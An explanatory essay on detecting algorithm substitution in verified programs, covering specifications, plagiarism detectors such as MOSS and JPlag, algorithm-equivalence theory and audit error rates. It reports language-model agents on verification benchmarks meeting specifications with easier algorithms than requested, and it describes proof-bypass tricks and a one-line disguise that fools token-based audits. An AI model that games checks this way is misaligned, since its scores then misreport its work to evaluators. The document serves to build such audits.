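# Detecting Algorithm Substitution with Code-Similarity Tools and Algorithm-Recognition Judges

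## How a program can be proved correct and still use the wrong algorithm

Formal verification means proving, with a computer checking every step, that a program meets its formal specification, which is a precise description of what it should compute. Algorithm substitution happens when someone asks for a particular algorithm and gets a program that uses a different, usually easier one. The program still meets the specification, so the proof is valid and every output is correct.

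This matters mostly because language models now write programs together with their proofs, and benchmarks score the models by whether the proofs check. If a task requires binary search and the benchmark counts a verified linear scan as a success, the score overstates what the model did. A fidelity audit checks, after verification, whether a submission uses the intended algorithm, meaning the one the task description specifies.

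### What a verifier guarantees

A formal specification consists of a precondition, a condition on the inputs that the caller must make true, and a postcondition, which relates the outputs to the inputs and must hold when the program returns. A verifier takes a specification, a program and a proof, and accepts them only if the proof establishes that the program meets the specification on every valid input. Three verifiers recur in this literature: Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier; Verus, which checks Rust programs; and Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. In Dafny and Verus, the programmer annotates the code and an automated solver fills in the logical steps between annotations. The hardest annotation to write is often the loop invariant, a statement that holds when a loop starts and after every pass through it. In Lean, the programmer writes the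 proof out more fully, usually as a script of proof commands.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, give the guarantee as a formula. Treat the specification as a relation R, the set of input-output pairs that it permits. If the verifier accepts a program p, then for every valid input x,

(x, p(x)) ∈ R.

This formula includes the program's output, p(x), but not the steps that produced it. Two programs that return the same output on every valid input therefore meet exactly the same specifications of this kind, however differently they work. The introductory guide to Dafny likewise explains that code calling a method can rely only on the method's annotations, and that the method could be any that satisfies them. Programmers usually want this, because they can replace a slow method with a fast one without rechecking the code that depends on it. It is a problem only when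 the request was for a particular algorithm.

### The first position at or above a target

Take a sorted array a with n elements, numbered from 0 to n − 1, and a number called the target. The task is to find the first position whose value is at least the target, or n if there is no such position. Programmers know this as the lower bound, and the function `bisect_left` in Python's *bisect* module computes it. In words, the postcondition is that everything to the left of the returned position r is below the target, and everything from r onward is at least the target. In symbols:

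```
requires  a[i] <= a[j]     for all 0 <= i <= j < n
ensures   0 <= r <= n
ensures   a[i] < target    for all 0 <= i < r
ensures   a[i] >= target   for all r <= i < n
```

For any given array and target, exactly one r satisfies this specification, so all correct programs return the same r on every input and testing their outputs cannot distinguish them. Here are two such programs.

```
linear scan                          binary search

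r := 0                               low := 0;  high := n
while r < n and a[r] < target:       while low < high:
    r := r + 1                           mid := (low + high) / 2, rounded down
return r                                 if a[mid] < target:


low := mid + 1


else:


high := mid
                                     return low
```

On the array 3, 8, 8, 15, 21 with target 16, the scan and the binary search both return 4. The scan compares all five elements with the target, while the binary search compares only three (8, then 21, then 15). The difference doesn't matter at this size, but with one million elements the scan may need a million comparisons. The binary search needs at most 20, because each pass at least halves the remaining range.

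The scan's proof uses one invariant, that every element before position r is below the target. This is true at the start, when there are no such elements, and it stays true because the loop moves past an element only after finding it below the target. If the loop ends at r = n, the last clause of the postcondition holds because no elements remain. Otherwise the loop ends at an element that is at least the target, and the clause holds because the elements are sorted, so every later element is also at least the target.

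Binary search needs a two-sided invariant: everything before `low` is below the target, and everything from `high` onward is at least the target. The proof that each pass preserves both halves relies on the array being sorted. If `a[mid]` is below the target, so is everything to its left, and `low` can move to `mid + 1`. When `low` and `high` meet, the two halves of the invariant give the postcondition. The proof also has to show that `mid` stays between `low` and `high`, since otherwise the program might read outside the array, and that the range shrinks on every pass. It is easy to get the shrinking wrong. With `low := mid` instead of `low := mid + 1`, the loop can run forever once a single element remains. In Verus, where programs use Rust's fixed-width integers, the proof must also rule out overflow in `low + high`, which can't happen with Dafny's unbounded integers.

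Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the same pair of searches in *P³* to illustrate how ease of proof can favor an algorithm other than the intended one. For a search, the intended algorithm needs only a few more lines of annotation, which a strong model will manage, but the difference grows with the complexity of the algorithm. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) report that agents in *Vero*, a benchmark of 43 multi-module Lean projects, can avoid reference algorithms that are hard to verify by writing simpler code that meets the same specifications.

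Running times give a rough idea of how much room specifications leave for inefficient algorithms. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) had an agent write verified Dafny solutions to competitive-programming problems, compiled them to Python and ran them on the original tests. Of 75 verified solutions to easy problems, 32 passed, 39 ran out of time and 4 ran out of memory. Of 52 to medium problems, 6 passed, 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. No failure came from a wrong answer. These numbers don't measure a substitution rate, because Dafny's sets and maps run slowly once compiled to Python, which presumably caused some of the timeouts.

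### Putting the cost into the specification

The obvious fix is to specify the running time as well. *Verifying Time Complexity of Binary Search using Dafny* (Morshtein, Ettinger and Tyszberowicz, 2021) does this with a ghost variable, t, which exists only during verification and goes up by one on each pass of the loop. The paper proves that t ≤ 2·log₂(n + 1) + 1, with the logarithm rounded down. For a million elements that allows 39 passes, which excludes the scan. The proof took a good deal of extra work: a recursive function that imitates the search, an invariant relating t to that function, and several lemmas about logarithms.

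The method has gaps as an audit. The counter measures only what the code adds to it, so t would stay at zero for a scan that never increments it. The postcondition in the paper is also weaker than the explicit bound proved on the way to it. It requires only that *some* function f of logarithmic growth exists with t ≤ f(n). For any single call, the constant function with value t qualifies, so a scan that counts its steps correctly also meets the postcondition. The explicit bound doesn't have this problem. Even a bound without these gaps would narrow the choice of algorithm without determining it. Merge sort and heapsort both take time proportional to n log n, so a program could meet that bound using one when the task required the other.

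### Two failures that are not substitution

A specification can be so weak that a useless program meets it. If the last clause of the specification above is deleted, a program that always returns 0 passes, because there are no elements before position 0 to violate the rest. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, describe a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order, which a program can satisfy by returning an empty list. Agarwal and colleagues give a subtler example, in which the request is for the leftmost occurrence of a number but the postcondition requires only *an* occurrence. For the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and the number 20, it permits position 3 as well as position 1. In all of these cases the program can return wrong answers, and a stronger postcondition fixes the problem. With algorithm substitution, stronger conditions on the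 output don't help, because the answers are already right.

Proof bypass is a separate problem, in which a submission gets past the verifier without a proof. In Dafny, the statement `assume false` lets the verifier prove any assertion that comes after it, because a contradiction implies everything. In Lean, the keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. A program that uses these constructs may not meet its specification. Much of this is easy to catch mechanically. Breen and colleagues reject any file that contains a construct from a short list, and use a language model to look for less obvious tricks. Ye and colleagues also reject proofs that depend on axioms outside an approved list. A linear scan submitted as binary search passes all of these checks, as it should, because its proof is sound.

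The distinction between bypass and substitution affects how to read published numbers. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) discusses the two separately, but its judge returns one yes-or-no verdict that covers both.

### What the audits compare

Code-similarity tools, such as the plagiarism detectors MOSS and JPlag, measure how much structure a submission shares with a reference solution. Structural matching searches a submission's syntax tree or control-flow graph for a pattern characteristic of the intended algorithm. An algorithm-recognition judge is a language model used to identify which algorithm the code implements, or to check whether it implements a named one.

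These audits work on different representations of a program. A token is the smallest meaningful unit of code. The line `r := r + 1` has five tokens: `r`, `:=`, `r`, `+` and `1`. Similarity tools commonly replace each name with a generic marker so that renaming a variable doesn't affect the comparison. The line then becomes name, assignment, name, plus, number. The line `low := mid + 1` from the binary search becomes the same sequence, although it does a different job.

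An abstract syntax tree represents the grammatical structure of the code. In the scan's tree, the root is the whole program, and its children are an assignment, a loop and a return. The loop's children are its condition and its body, which is a single assignment. In the binary search's tree, the loop body is an assignment followed by an if-else with one assignment in each branch. Neither tree includes spacing or comments.

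A control-flow graph shows the orders in which instructions can run. Its nodes are stretches of code without jumps, and its arrows lead from each stretch to those that can run next. The scan's graph has one cycle, made up of the test and the increment, with an exit to the return. The binary search's graph also has one cycle, but inside it the path forks at the comparison with a[mid] and rejoins before the next test of low < high.

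All three representations differ clearly between these two programs. However, changing one line of the binary search, from `mid := (low + high) / 2` to `mid := low`, turns it into a linear scan. It examines position 0, then 1, then 2, and stops at the first element that is at least the target. It meets the same postcondition but may need a million comparisons on a million elements. Its control-flow graph still has the same shape as the binary search's, and its tokens and syntax tree differ in a single expression. Apart from variable names and the spare variable `mid`, it is the linear search that Zhao and colleagues print as a textbook example, so such a program need not be a deliberate disguise. It is just as easy to write a legitimate variant that looks different. A binary search that calls itself on half of the array uses the intended algorithm but has no loop, so it looks unlike the version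 above.

### Counting an audit's mistakes

Throughout, "positive" means "uses the intended algorithm". An audit can then go wrong in two ways. A false flag is the rejection of a submission that does use the intended algorithm, and a missed substitution is the acceptance of one that doesn't. Suppose an audit examines 100 verified submissions, with these invented counts:

| | Audit accepts | Audit rejects | Total |
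|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the intended algorithm | 72 | 8 (false flags) | 80 |
| Uses another algorithm | 5 (missed substitutions) | 15 | 20 |

The next table defines the usual measures and sets this audit beside one that accepts everything.

| Measure | Definition | This audit | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-accept rate, or recall | share of faithful submissions that the audit accepts | 72/80 = 0.90 | 1.00 |
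| False-accept rate | share of substituted submissions that the audit accepts | 5/20 = 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Precision | share of accepted submissions that are faithful | 72/77 = 0.94 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Low recall therefore means many false flags. The false-accept rate, not recall, measures how many substitutions got through. Much of the plagiarism literature uses the opposite convention, in which a positive is a case of copying, so its figures need converting before they can be compared with these. If "positive" meant "substituted", the same audit would have a recall of 15/20, or 0.75, and an F1 of 0.70.

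F1 is a poor guide when most submissions are faithful. The audit in the table, which catches three quarters of the substitutions, scores 0.92, and an audit that accepts everything scores 0.89. Precision changes with the mix of submissions even when the audit behaves the same way. If only 40 of the 100 submissions were faithful, the same true-accept and false-accept rates would give 36 correct acceptances and 15 missed substitutions, and precision would fall from 0.94 to 0.71. The two rates don't depend on the mix, provided that the faithful and substituted programs are of similar kinds from one set to the next. Amster and colleagues, whose judge checks specifications rather than algorithms, report the average of the recalls for the two classes, which they call macro recall. By that measure, the audit in the table scores 0.825 and accepting everything scores 0.5.

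## Theory of when two programs use the same algorithm

When a specification permits only one output for each input, all verified submissions compute the same function, but they may use different algorithms, such as linear scan and binary search. An audit has to find out which algorithm each one uses. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Abstract Syntax Tree Patterns for Algorithm Recognition* (Neumüller, Straub and colleagues, 2026) makes the common argument that algorithm recognition is impossible in general because no method can always decide whether two programs are equivalent. That argument does not establish a limit on these audits, because verification has already proved the submissions equivalent. Recognition does have a limit here, but showing it takes a different argument.

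Computing the same function is too loose a test of whether two programs use the same algorithm, and having the same text is too strict, because adding a comment changes the text. *A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2025) gives the example of finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects every point in a network. A fast algorithm and an exhaustive search can return the same answers, but nobody would call them the same algorithm. The everyday notion of "the same algorithm" lies between these two tests, and researchers disagree about whether it can be defined exactly.

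### The argument against an exact definition

The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise equivalence relation that groups together programs that express the same algorithm. An equivalence relation must be transitive, meaning that if A is equivalent to B, and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no such relation matches the everyday notion. They consider only deterministic programs that do a bounded amount of work per step and don't interact with anything as they run. This restriction strengthens their argument, because a definition that worked for all programs would also work for these.

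Competent people disagree about when two programs use the same algorithm. Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, has several versions. The usual modern version repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder on division by the smaller. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. For 1,000,000 and 1, the modern version takes one division and Euclid's takes 999,999 subtractions, yet most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm. A third version, also called Euclid's algorithm, replaces the remainder with the distance from the larger number to the nearest multiple of the smaller. Starting from 8 and 5, it computes 2, 1 and 0, while the modern version computes 3, 2, 1 and 0. On some inputs, these two versions have no intermediate state in common.

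Translating everything into a low-level language doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the translation can erase the difference people were arguing about. On a Turing machine that stores each number as a row of marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the division and subtraction versions can become the same program.

Whether two programs use the same algorithm also depends on what someone wants the algorithm for. Suppose one program computes g, another computes f, and someone needs f(g(x)). They could compute g(x) once and store it, or recompute each character of g(x) whenever the program for f reads it. If both programs run in linear time and logarithmic space, storing keeps the time linear but may take linear space. Recomputing keeps the space logarithmic but may take quadratic time. These are different algorithms to someone with strict limits on time or memory,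 but the choice is an implementation detail to someone with plenty of both.

Transitivity causes the most trouble. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion (placing each paper among those already in order) and then merging the stacks in pairs. This is merge sort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if one stack holds them all. Changing the stack size slightly looks like an implementation detail, but a series of such changes leads from merge sort to insertion sort, and transitivity would then make them the same algorithm. Quicksort, which splits an array around a chosen element called the pivot, has a similar problem. Programmers often use the median of three elements as the pivot, and using five instead hardly matters. But if the number keeps growing, finding the first pivot eventually takes about as much work as sorting the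 whole array.

This is a good argument against the all-purpose definition that Shore wanted, but it applies much less to an audit. Blass and colleagues expect any useful notion of sameness to serve a fairly specific purpose, and an audit has one. Auditors only need to decide whether a submission counts as, say, merge sort, rather than classify all programs. A somewhat arbitrary cutoff on the size of the stacks is fine for that, provided everyone knows what it is. Plain insertion sort is clearly not merge sort, even if the cases in between are unclear.

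### Proposed definitions

Gurevich had earlier given an exact definition for a narrower purpose. He describes a sequential algorithm by its states, its initial states and the rule that leads from each state to the next, and he calls two algorithms behaviorally equivalent if they share all three. Abstract state machines are a notation for writing such rules at any level of detail, and he proved that every sequential algorithm is behaviorally equivalent to one. *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) extends the approach to algorithms that interact with their surroundings, and still requires equivalent algorithms to have the same states and vocabulary.

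Behavioral equivalence is far too strict a test for substitution, because renaming a variable changes the states. It can also be too loose, because it ignores what happens within a step. Blass and colleagues describe a decision tree with 63 yes-or-no entries, of which any one run needs only 6. A machine that looks up all 63 in a single step is behaviorally equivalent to one that looks up only the 6 it needs. To distinguish the two machines, their writer must record the lookups in the state, and so must decide beforehand that lookups matter.

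Noson Yanofsky takes a more limited approach, as Blass and colleagues describe it. He considers only standard constructions of primitive recursive functions (roughly, functions computable with loops whose number of passes is fixed in advance) and lists situations in which two programs should count as equivalent. He doubts that his list is complete and considers the judgment ultimately subjective. Yiannis Moschovakis identifies an algorithm with a system of recursive equations, such as those that define sorting a list as merging its two sorted halves. That suits merge sort well, but an auditor would still have to work out which equations a given loop implements.

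*Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, so two programs with different syntax can express the same one. Whether two programs count as the same algorithm then depends on what a trace records. If traces recorded every comparison, a linear scan and a binary search would count as different algorithms, but so would two binary searches that round the midpoint in different directions.

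Doubrovinski replaces the yes-or-no question of whether two programs use the same algorithm with a distance between them. He considers transformations that never change what any program computes, such as renaming variables. A chain of these transformations can turn one program into another. He scores each chain by the length of the shortest description of its most complicated transformation, and the distance between two programs is the lowest score of any chain connecting them. Pasting the second program into the first as dead code, one character at a time, and then running it in place of the live code does not guarantee a small distance. The transformation that makes the switch must be safe for every program of this form, and no simple transformation can check that the live code and the dead code compute the same function. Doubrovinski proves that the distances between programs for the same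 function have no upper limit.

The distance is of little use for an audit, though. For functions defined on infinitely many inputs, Doubrovinski proves that no procedure can approximate it even roughly, including one with an oracle that can tell whether any program halts. The distance between two programs is also at most about the combined length of their shortest descriptions, because a single transformation can turn one into the other and leave all other programs unchanged. The linear scan and the binary search are both a few lines long, so the distance between them can't be very large.

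### Why no checker can be right about every program

Suppose that everyone does agree on a criterion. A submission must use merge sort on every input, and bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighboring elements that are out of order, doesn't count. Now take any property P of whole numbers that a program can check, and consider this submission:

```
sort(a):
    n := length of a
    if P(n):  bubble_sort(a)
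    else:     merge_sort(a)
```

The program always terminates and sorts correctly. It uses bubble sort on some input exactly when some n has property P, so a checker has to determine whether such an n exists.

No algorithm can decide, for every P, whether some n satisfies it. Let M be any program that takes no input, and let P(n) mean that M halts within n steps. One can check P(n) for a particular n by running M for n steps. *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* gives the loop for ten steps. But P(n) holds for some n exactly when M halts, so a checker that was right about all of these sorting programs would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

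Requiring a proof of correctness makes no difference. The same proof works for every M because both branches sort and simulating n steps always ends. A verifier could accept every program in this family without anyone knowing which of them ever use bubble sort.

Asking about running time doesn't help either. If M halts after t steps, the program uses bubble sort on every list of t or more elements, and its worst-case time grows like n². If M never halts, the time grows like n log n, because the simulation adds only an amount proportional to n. *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Gajser, 2013) similarly uses machines that simulate another machine for as many steps as their input is long, and proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a machine runs in constant, polynomial or exponential time. In reply to the online question *Are runtime bounds in P decidable?*,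 Emanuele Viola proved that even for machines known to run in polynomial time, no algorithm can decide whether the running time grows no faster than a particular power of n.

Rice's theorem, the best-known general result of this kind, concerns only the function that a program computes, so it doesn't cover these questions. Moyen and Simonsen (2019), in *More Intensional Versions of Rice's Theorem*, extend it to properties such as time and memory use. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2021), in *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics*, prove that no algorithm can pick out exactly the programs that sort in time proportional to n log n.

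An audit can avoid false flags only by missing some substitutions. If it always gives a verdict, it can catch every substitution only by falsely flagging some faithful programs. Baldan and colleagues give an extreme example for running time. If a checker covers all programs, including those that don't terminate, and never wrongly certifies one as needing at least cubic time, it must refuse to certify at least one program in every complexity class, including some that take exponential time.

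The theorem matters less for ordinary submissions than it might seem. It rules out any automatic checker, including a language model, that is right about every possible program. It doesn't rule out correct verdicts on particular programs, a checker that sometimes answers "unclear", or a low error rate on the programs that people and models actually submit. An audit can also reject any program whose choice of algorithm depends on a condition the audit can't analyze. This would produce some false flags, but probably not many, because the condition in an ordinary sorting program is more likely to be something like n < 16 than a simulation of another program. Anyone can see which inputs satisfy n < 16, but they can't tell from the code whether a merge sort that uses insertion sort for short lists still counts as merge sort.

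### Levels at which a task can fix the method

Whether two programs count as using the same algorithm depends on how much of the method the task is meant to specify. Some tasks state only the problem, so any correct program is acceptable. A task can also limit the asymptotic running time, meaning how the running time grows with the size of the input. A more specific task can name a strategy, such as quicksort, or a variant of it, such as quicksort with a random pivot.

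Union-find, a data structure that tracks groups as they merge, shows how much the level matters. The operation `union(a, b)` merges the groups of a and b, and `find(a)` returns an element that represents a's group, so two elements are in the same group exactly when `find` returns the same element for both. In the usual implementation, each element points to a parent, and following the pointers leads to a root, which represents the group. A union makes one root point to the other. With poor choices of which root points to which, n elements can form one long chain, and a find from the far end follows n − 1 pointers.

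Programmers use two improvements. Union by rank gives each root a number, initially 0, and makes the root with the lower rank point to the one with the higher. When the ranks are equal, either root can point to the other, and the rank of the remaining root goes up by one. A root of rank k therefore has at least 2ᵏ elements in its group, so no path is longer than log₂ n. For a million elements that is at most 19 pointers. Path compression makes every element that a find passes through point directly to the root, which shortens later finds. These are the standard bounds for m operations on n elements, where m is at least n:

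| Version | Longest single find | Total time, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Neither improvement | n − 1 pointers | m·n |
| Path compression only | n − 1 pointers | m·log n |
| Union by rank only | log₂ n pointers | m·log n |
| Both | log₂ n pointers | m·α(n) |

Here α is the inverse Ackermann function, which is at most 4 for any n that could come up in practice.

All four versions can meet the same specification, so a task that states only the problem accepts them all. A limit of m·log n on the total time excludes the version with neither improvement, but it also allows a program with no trees, which stores a group label for each element and relabels the smaller group at each union. Whenever an element's label changes, its group at least doubles in size, so no label changes more than log₂ n times. A task that names the strategy, trees of parent pointers, excludes the labeling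 program but allows the slow version again. To require both improvements, the task has to name the variant. Even then, it is unclear whether union by size, which compares the number of elements instead of the ranks and has the same m·α(n) bound, is an acceptable replacement.

### The sieve that was trial division

The Sieve of Eratosthenes finds primes in a list of the numbers from 2 upward. It repeatedly takes the next number not yet crossed off, which must be prime, and crosses off that prime's multiples by counting along the list. For 17, it crosses off 289, 306, 323 and so on, since the smaller multiples were already crossed off for smaller primes. For more than 30 years, introductions to functional programming used a two-line program that supposedly implemented this algorithm. The program takes the first number in the list as a prime, divides each remaining number by it, removes those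 that leave no remainder, and repeats this on the rest. It produces the right primes, so it meets any correct specification of the output.

O'Neill (2009), in *The Genuine Sieve of Eratosthenes*, showed that the program is really a form of trial division, which tests each number by dividing it by smaller primes. In finding the first 100 primes, the sieve crosses off 15 multiples of 17. The two-line program divides 99 numbers by 17, and only five of those are multiples. O'Neill derived the time that each method needs to find all primes up to n:

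| Method | Time, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Sieve of Eratosthenes | n·log log n |
| Trial division, stopping at the square root | n·√n / (log n)² |
| The two-line program | n² / (log n)² |

The two-line program is slower than ordinary trial division because it divides each prime by every smaller prime, instead of stopping at the square root. For primes up to a million, it does about 3 billion divisions on the primes alone, while the sieve crosses off numbers a little over 2 million times. O'Neill's fastest version of the real sieve was nearly a thousand times faster than the two-line program at finding about 5,000 primes.

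O'Neill argues that the way a program removes the multiples is part of the algorithm, so capturing the idea of the sieve is not enough. Nykänen agrees in *Note on the Genuine Sieve of Eratosthenes* and points out that a 2007 Haskell textbook gives the two-line program. If expert authors can mislabel a program for decades, programmers' names for their code are a risky source of labels for testing an audit.

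Running time is not a safe substitute for inspecting the method either. Richard Bird wrote a version that uses only lists, which O'Neill presents as a faithful sieve. It is asymptotically slower than ordinary trial division by a factor of log log n, although it is faster at all practical sizes. O'Neill's own first version takes time proportional to n·log n·log log n because it stores the upcoming multiples in a tree. Requiring a program to run in time proportional to n·log log n would exclude both genuine sieves.

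Rosetta Code, a website that collects solutions to the same tasks in many programming languages, has a written criterion for this algorithm. Its *Sieve of Eratosthenes* page requires solutions to find the primes with the sieve itself and permits only two optimizations: stopping the outer loop at the square root of the limit, and starting each round of crossing off at the square of the prime. Programs that skip the even numbers from the outset belong in a separate, alternative version. O'Neill's fastest program skips all multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7, so it would not qualify as a main solution, although it is certainly not trial division. On the page *Talk:Sieve of Eratosthenes*, a contributor argued in 2007 that all the examples should use the same algorithm and that the task description should set it out.

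An audit needs a written criterion like this, at a stated level, before anyone chooses a tool. For the lower bound, the criterion could be that each comparison with the target must rule out at least a quarter of the remaining elements until fewer than 16 remain. This accepts binary searches written as loops or as recursive calls, and it allows a short scan at the end. It excludes the program with `mid := low`, however much it looks like a binary search. Some studies of student programs instead judge a program by whether it computes certain key values.

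An audit's error rates are undefined without a criterion for when two programs use the same algorithm. Suppose an audit of ten verified union-find submissions accepts the four that use both union by rank and path compression, and rejects the six that use only union by rank. All ten verdicts are correct if the task requires both improvements. If the task only limits the total time to m·log n, all ten submissions are faithful and the true-accept rate is 0.4.

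## Tests of plagiarism and clone detectors as algorithm checkers

An auditor with a written criterion for the intended algorithm still has to apply it to hundreds or thousands of submissions. Plagiarism detectors might reduce this work because they can compare programs in bulk, but their developers built them to find copied code, and two people can write the same algorithm independently.

### How MOSS selects fingerprints

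*Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes the method behind MOSS, which Aiken has run as an online service since 1997. MOSS first cleans up each file, which for program code can mean removing white space and replacing every variable name with the same symbol. It then takes every run of k consecutive symbols, called a k-gram, and converts it to a number with a hash function. Identical k-grams always get the same number, while different k-grams rarely do.

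A file has nearly as many k-grams as symbols, so an index of every hash would take up more space than the files. MOSS therefore keeps only some of the hashes, which serve as the file's fingerprints. It slides a window of w hashes along the sequence and keeps the smallest hash in each window. If several tie, the basic method keeps the rightmost.

Fragments of the two lower-bound programs show how this works with k = 3 and w = 3. The linear scan ends with `r := r + 1` and `return r`. The binary search ends its loop with `low := mid + 1`, `else` and `high := mid`. V stands for a variable, A for an assignment, P for a plus sign, N for a number, R for `return` and E for `else`. The hashes, chosen for illustration, are VAV = 52, AVP = 17, VPN = 40, PNR = 63, NRV = 28, PNE = 9, NEV = 71 and EVA = 35.

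```
               linear scan            binary search

symbols        V A V P N R V          V A V P N E V A V
hashes         52 17 40 63 28         52 17 40 9 71 35 52

windows        (52 17 40) -> 17       (52 17 40) -> 17
               (17 40 63) -> 17       (17 40  9) -> 9
               (40 63 28) -> 28       (40  9 71) -> 9
                                      ( 9 71 35) -> 9
                                      (71 35 52) -> 35

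fingerprints   17, 28                 17, 9, 35
```

The two fragments share fingerprint 17 because `r := r + 1` and `low := mid + 1` both become V A V P N.

MOSS would find this match whatever the hash values were. If two files share a run of at least w + k − 1 symbols, here 5, the run contains w consecutive k-grams, which fill a window. Both files have the same hashes in that window, so MOSS keeps the same smallest one from each. MOSS can't match runs shorter than k, except when two different k-grams happen to have the same hash. It may or may not find a run of intermediate length, depending on the hashes. For example, V A V occurs on its own at the end of the binary search fragment, but its hash is never the smallest in a window.

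An older method kept every hash divisible by some number p, which doesn't guarantee a fingerprint in every long stretch of text. In 500,000 web pages, with p = 50, Schleimer and colleagues found a stretch of more than 29,900 characters with no fingerprint. Their own method, which keeps the smallest hash in each window of w hashes, also keeps few hashes overall. Two neighboring windows together cover w + 1 hashes, and moving from one to the next adds a fingerprint only if the smallest of these comes first or last. For random hashes, that happens with probability 2/(w + 1), or about 2% for a window of 100.

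MOSS then looks up each file's fingerprints in an index of all the files and ranks pairs of files by how many fingerprints they share. It can also discard fingerprints that come from material an instructor supplied. An audit of verified programs would need this feature, since every submission to a task contains the same specification.

### How JPlag covers one program with pieces of another

JPlag uses much coarser tokens. In Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen's *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag* (2002), the default tokens for Java mark declarations, assignments, method calls, and the beginnings and ends of structures such as loops and conditionals. They leave out names, operators and operands, so `count++` and `count = 0` both produce the same assignment token.

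To compare two programs, JPlag uses a method called greedy string tiling. It finds the longest run of tokens that occurs in both, marks the run as a tile in each program, and repeats the search among the unmarked tokens. It stops when no shared run reaches a minimum length M, which is 9 by default. The tiles can be in a different order in the two programs. Wise, in *YAP3*, developed a fast form of the method after noticing that students shuffled independent pieces of code. For programs A and B with |A| and |B| tokens, the similarity is

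sim(A, B) = 2 × (length of all tiles) / (|A| + |B|).

Here are the scan and the binary search in tokens like JPlag's, without declarations:

```
scan            assign  while  assign  end-while  return

binary search   assign  assign  while  assign  if  assign
                else  assign  end-if  end-while  return
```

With M = 2, the longest shared run is *assign, while, assign*, and the next longest is *end-while, return*. Together they cover five tokens in each program, so the similarity is 2 × 5 / (5 + 11), or 0.63. The score is below 1 because the binary search is longer than the scan, even though the tiles cover the entire scan. For the same reason, a faithful submission three times as long as the reference can't score above 0.5. With the default M = 9, the scan and the binary search score 0.

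Helmholtz's *JPlag*, an entry in a German research association's software directory, describes the current tool as open source, able to run locally and still under development at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The tool still compares structure that it extracts from parse trees. MVNRepository's *JPlag*, a directory entry for the Java package, lists version 6.3.0. JPlag's documentation describes options to ignore code common to all submissions, compare new submissions with old ones and join neighboring matches across short gaps. Another option normalizes the token sequence for Java and C++ to counter inserted and reordered statements.

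The supported languages include Rust but not Dafny or Lean. An auditor could compile Dafny submissions to Python first, as Breen and colleagues did to measure running times. Compiling would remove the proof annotations, which would otherwise affect the scores, but the compiler would add its own patterns to every program. For Verus, the auditor would probably have to strip the annotations from the Rust code.

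### Taking the nearest reference

To use such a tool in a fidelity audit, an auditor collects one library of solutions that use the intended algorithm and another of solutions that use easier rivals. For each submission, the auditor finds the highest similarity to any solution in the intended-algorithm library, s⁺, and to any solution in the rival library, s⁻. The audit accepts the submission if s⁺ is greater than s⁻. It can also return "unclear" if the two are close or both are low.

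Comparing the two scores is safer than setting a fixed cutoff, because typical scores vary with the task and the tool. Prechelt and colleagues, whose aim was to find copies, found that any cutoff from 47% to 85% separated copies from independent work in one set of student programs, but only cutoffs from 44% to 56% did so in another. MOSS generally gave lower scores than JPlag on the same programs, so Prechelt and colleagues used a fixed cutoff of 30% for MOSS and 50% for JPlag.

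Nearest-reference auditing requires the auditor to anticipate the rival algorithms, because a submission that uses an unexpected one will still be nearer to one library than the other. It also requires a tool that returns every score. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) notes that MOSS returns only some of its similarity values, omitting many of the low ones, and strictly limits use. Dolos, a newer open-source detector, returns scores but does not support programs with several files, such as the multi-module projects in *Vero*.

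The sorted-array task shows what can go wrong even with a sensible library. Suppose it contains the binary search with a loop as the intended solution and the linear scan as the rival. One submission is a recursive binary search, whose tokens are *if, return, end-if, assign, if, call, return, else, call, return, end-if*. Another is the binary search with `mid := low`, which is really a linear scan. With M = 2, the scores are:

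| Submission | Similarity to binary search | Similarity to linear scan | Audit | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive binary search | 0.18 | 0 | Accepts | Yes |
| Plain linear scan | 0.63 | 1.00 | Rejects | Yes |
| Binary search with `mid := low` | 1.00 | 0.63 | Accepts | No |

The verdict on the recursive program depends on a shared run of only two tokens, *assign, if*. With M = 3, the program would score 0 against both references, and the audit would be inconclusive. Adding a recursive binary search to the library fixes that.

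Adding programs to the libraries does not fix the `mid := low` case. JPlag's tokens omit the right side of an assignment, so this program and the real binary search have identical token sequences. Even if the auditor adds it to the rivals, it scores 1.00 against both libraries. A tool that keeps operators, as in the MOSS example above, could tell the two apart, but only if the auditor had thought to include this rival.

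### Common origin and common algorithm

The main objection to using these tools as algorithm checkers is that they measure common origin. Independent programmers who implement the same algorithm tend to share short idioms, such as advancing an index or swapping two elements. Schleimer and colleagues treat such matches as noise and recommend making k large enough to exclude them. In their informal tests, most reported matches at one value of k came from copying, while slightly smaller values produced many obvious false positives. An algorithm audit needs some of the excluded matches as evidence.

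Implementations of the same algorithm can differ greatly in their larger structure. One merge sort may call itself on each half of a list and build new lists as it merges. Another may use nested loops to merge runs of one element, then two, then four, within a pair of arrays. The two have little in common outside the merging step, and even there one may use list operations while the other uses indices.

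The most useful measurement of this comes from Prechelt and colleagues' original evaluation of JPlag. One set contained student programs for one-dimensional k-means clustering, which divides numbers into groups by repeatedly assigning each number to the nearest group mean and recomputing the means. The assignment fixed the distance function and the starting means, so the students had little freedom to vary the algorithm. The programs averaged 118 lines, and a manual check found no plagiarism. The highest similarity between any two programs was 27%.

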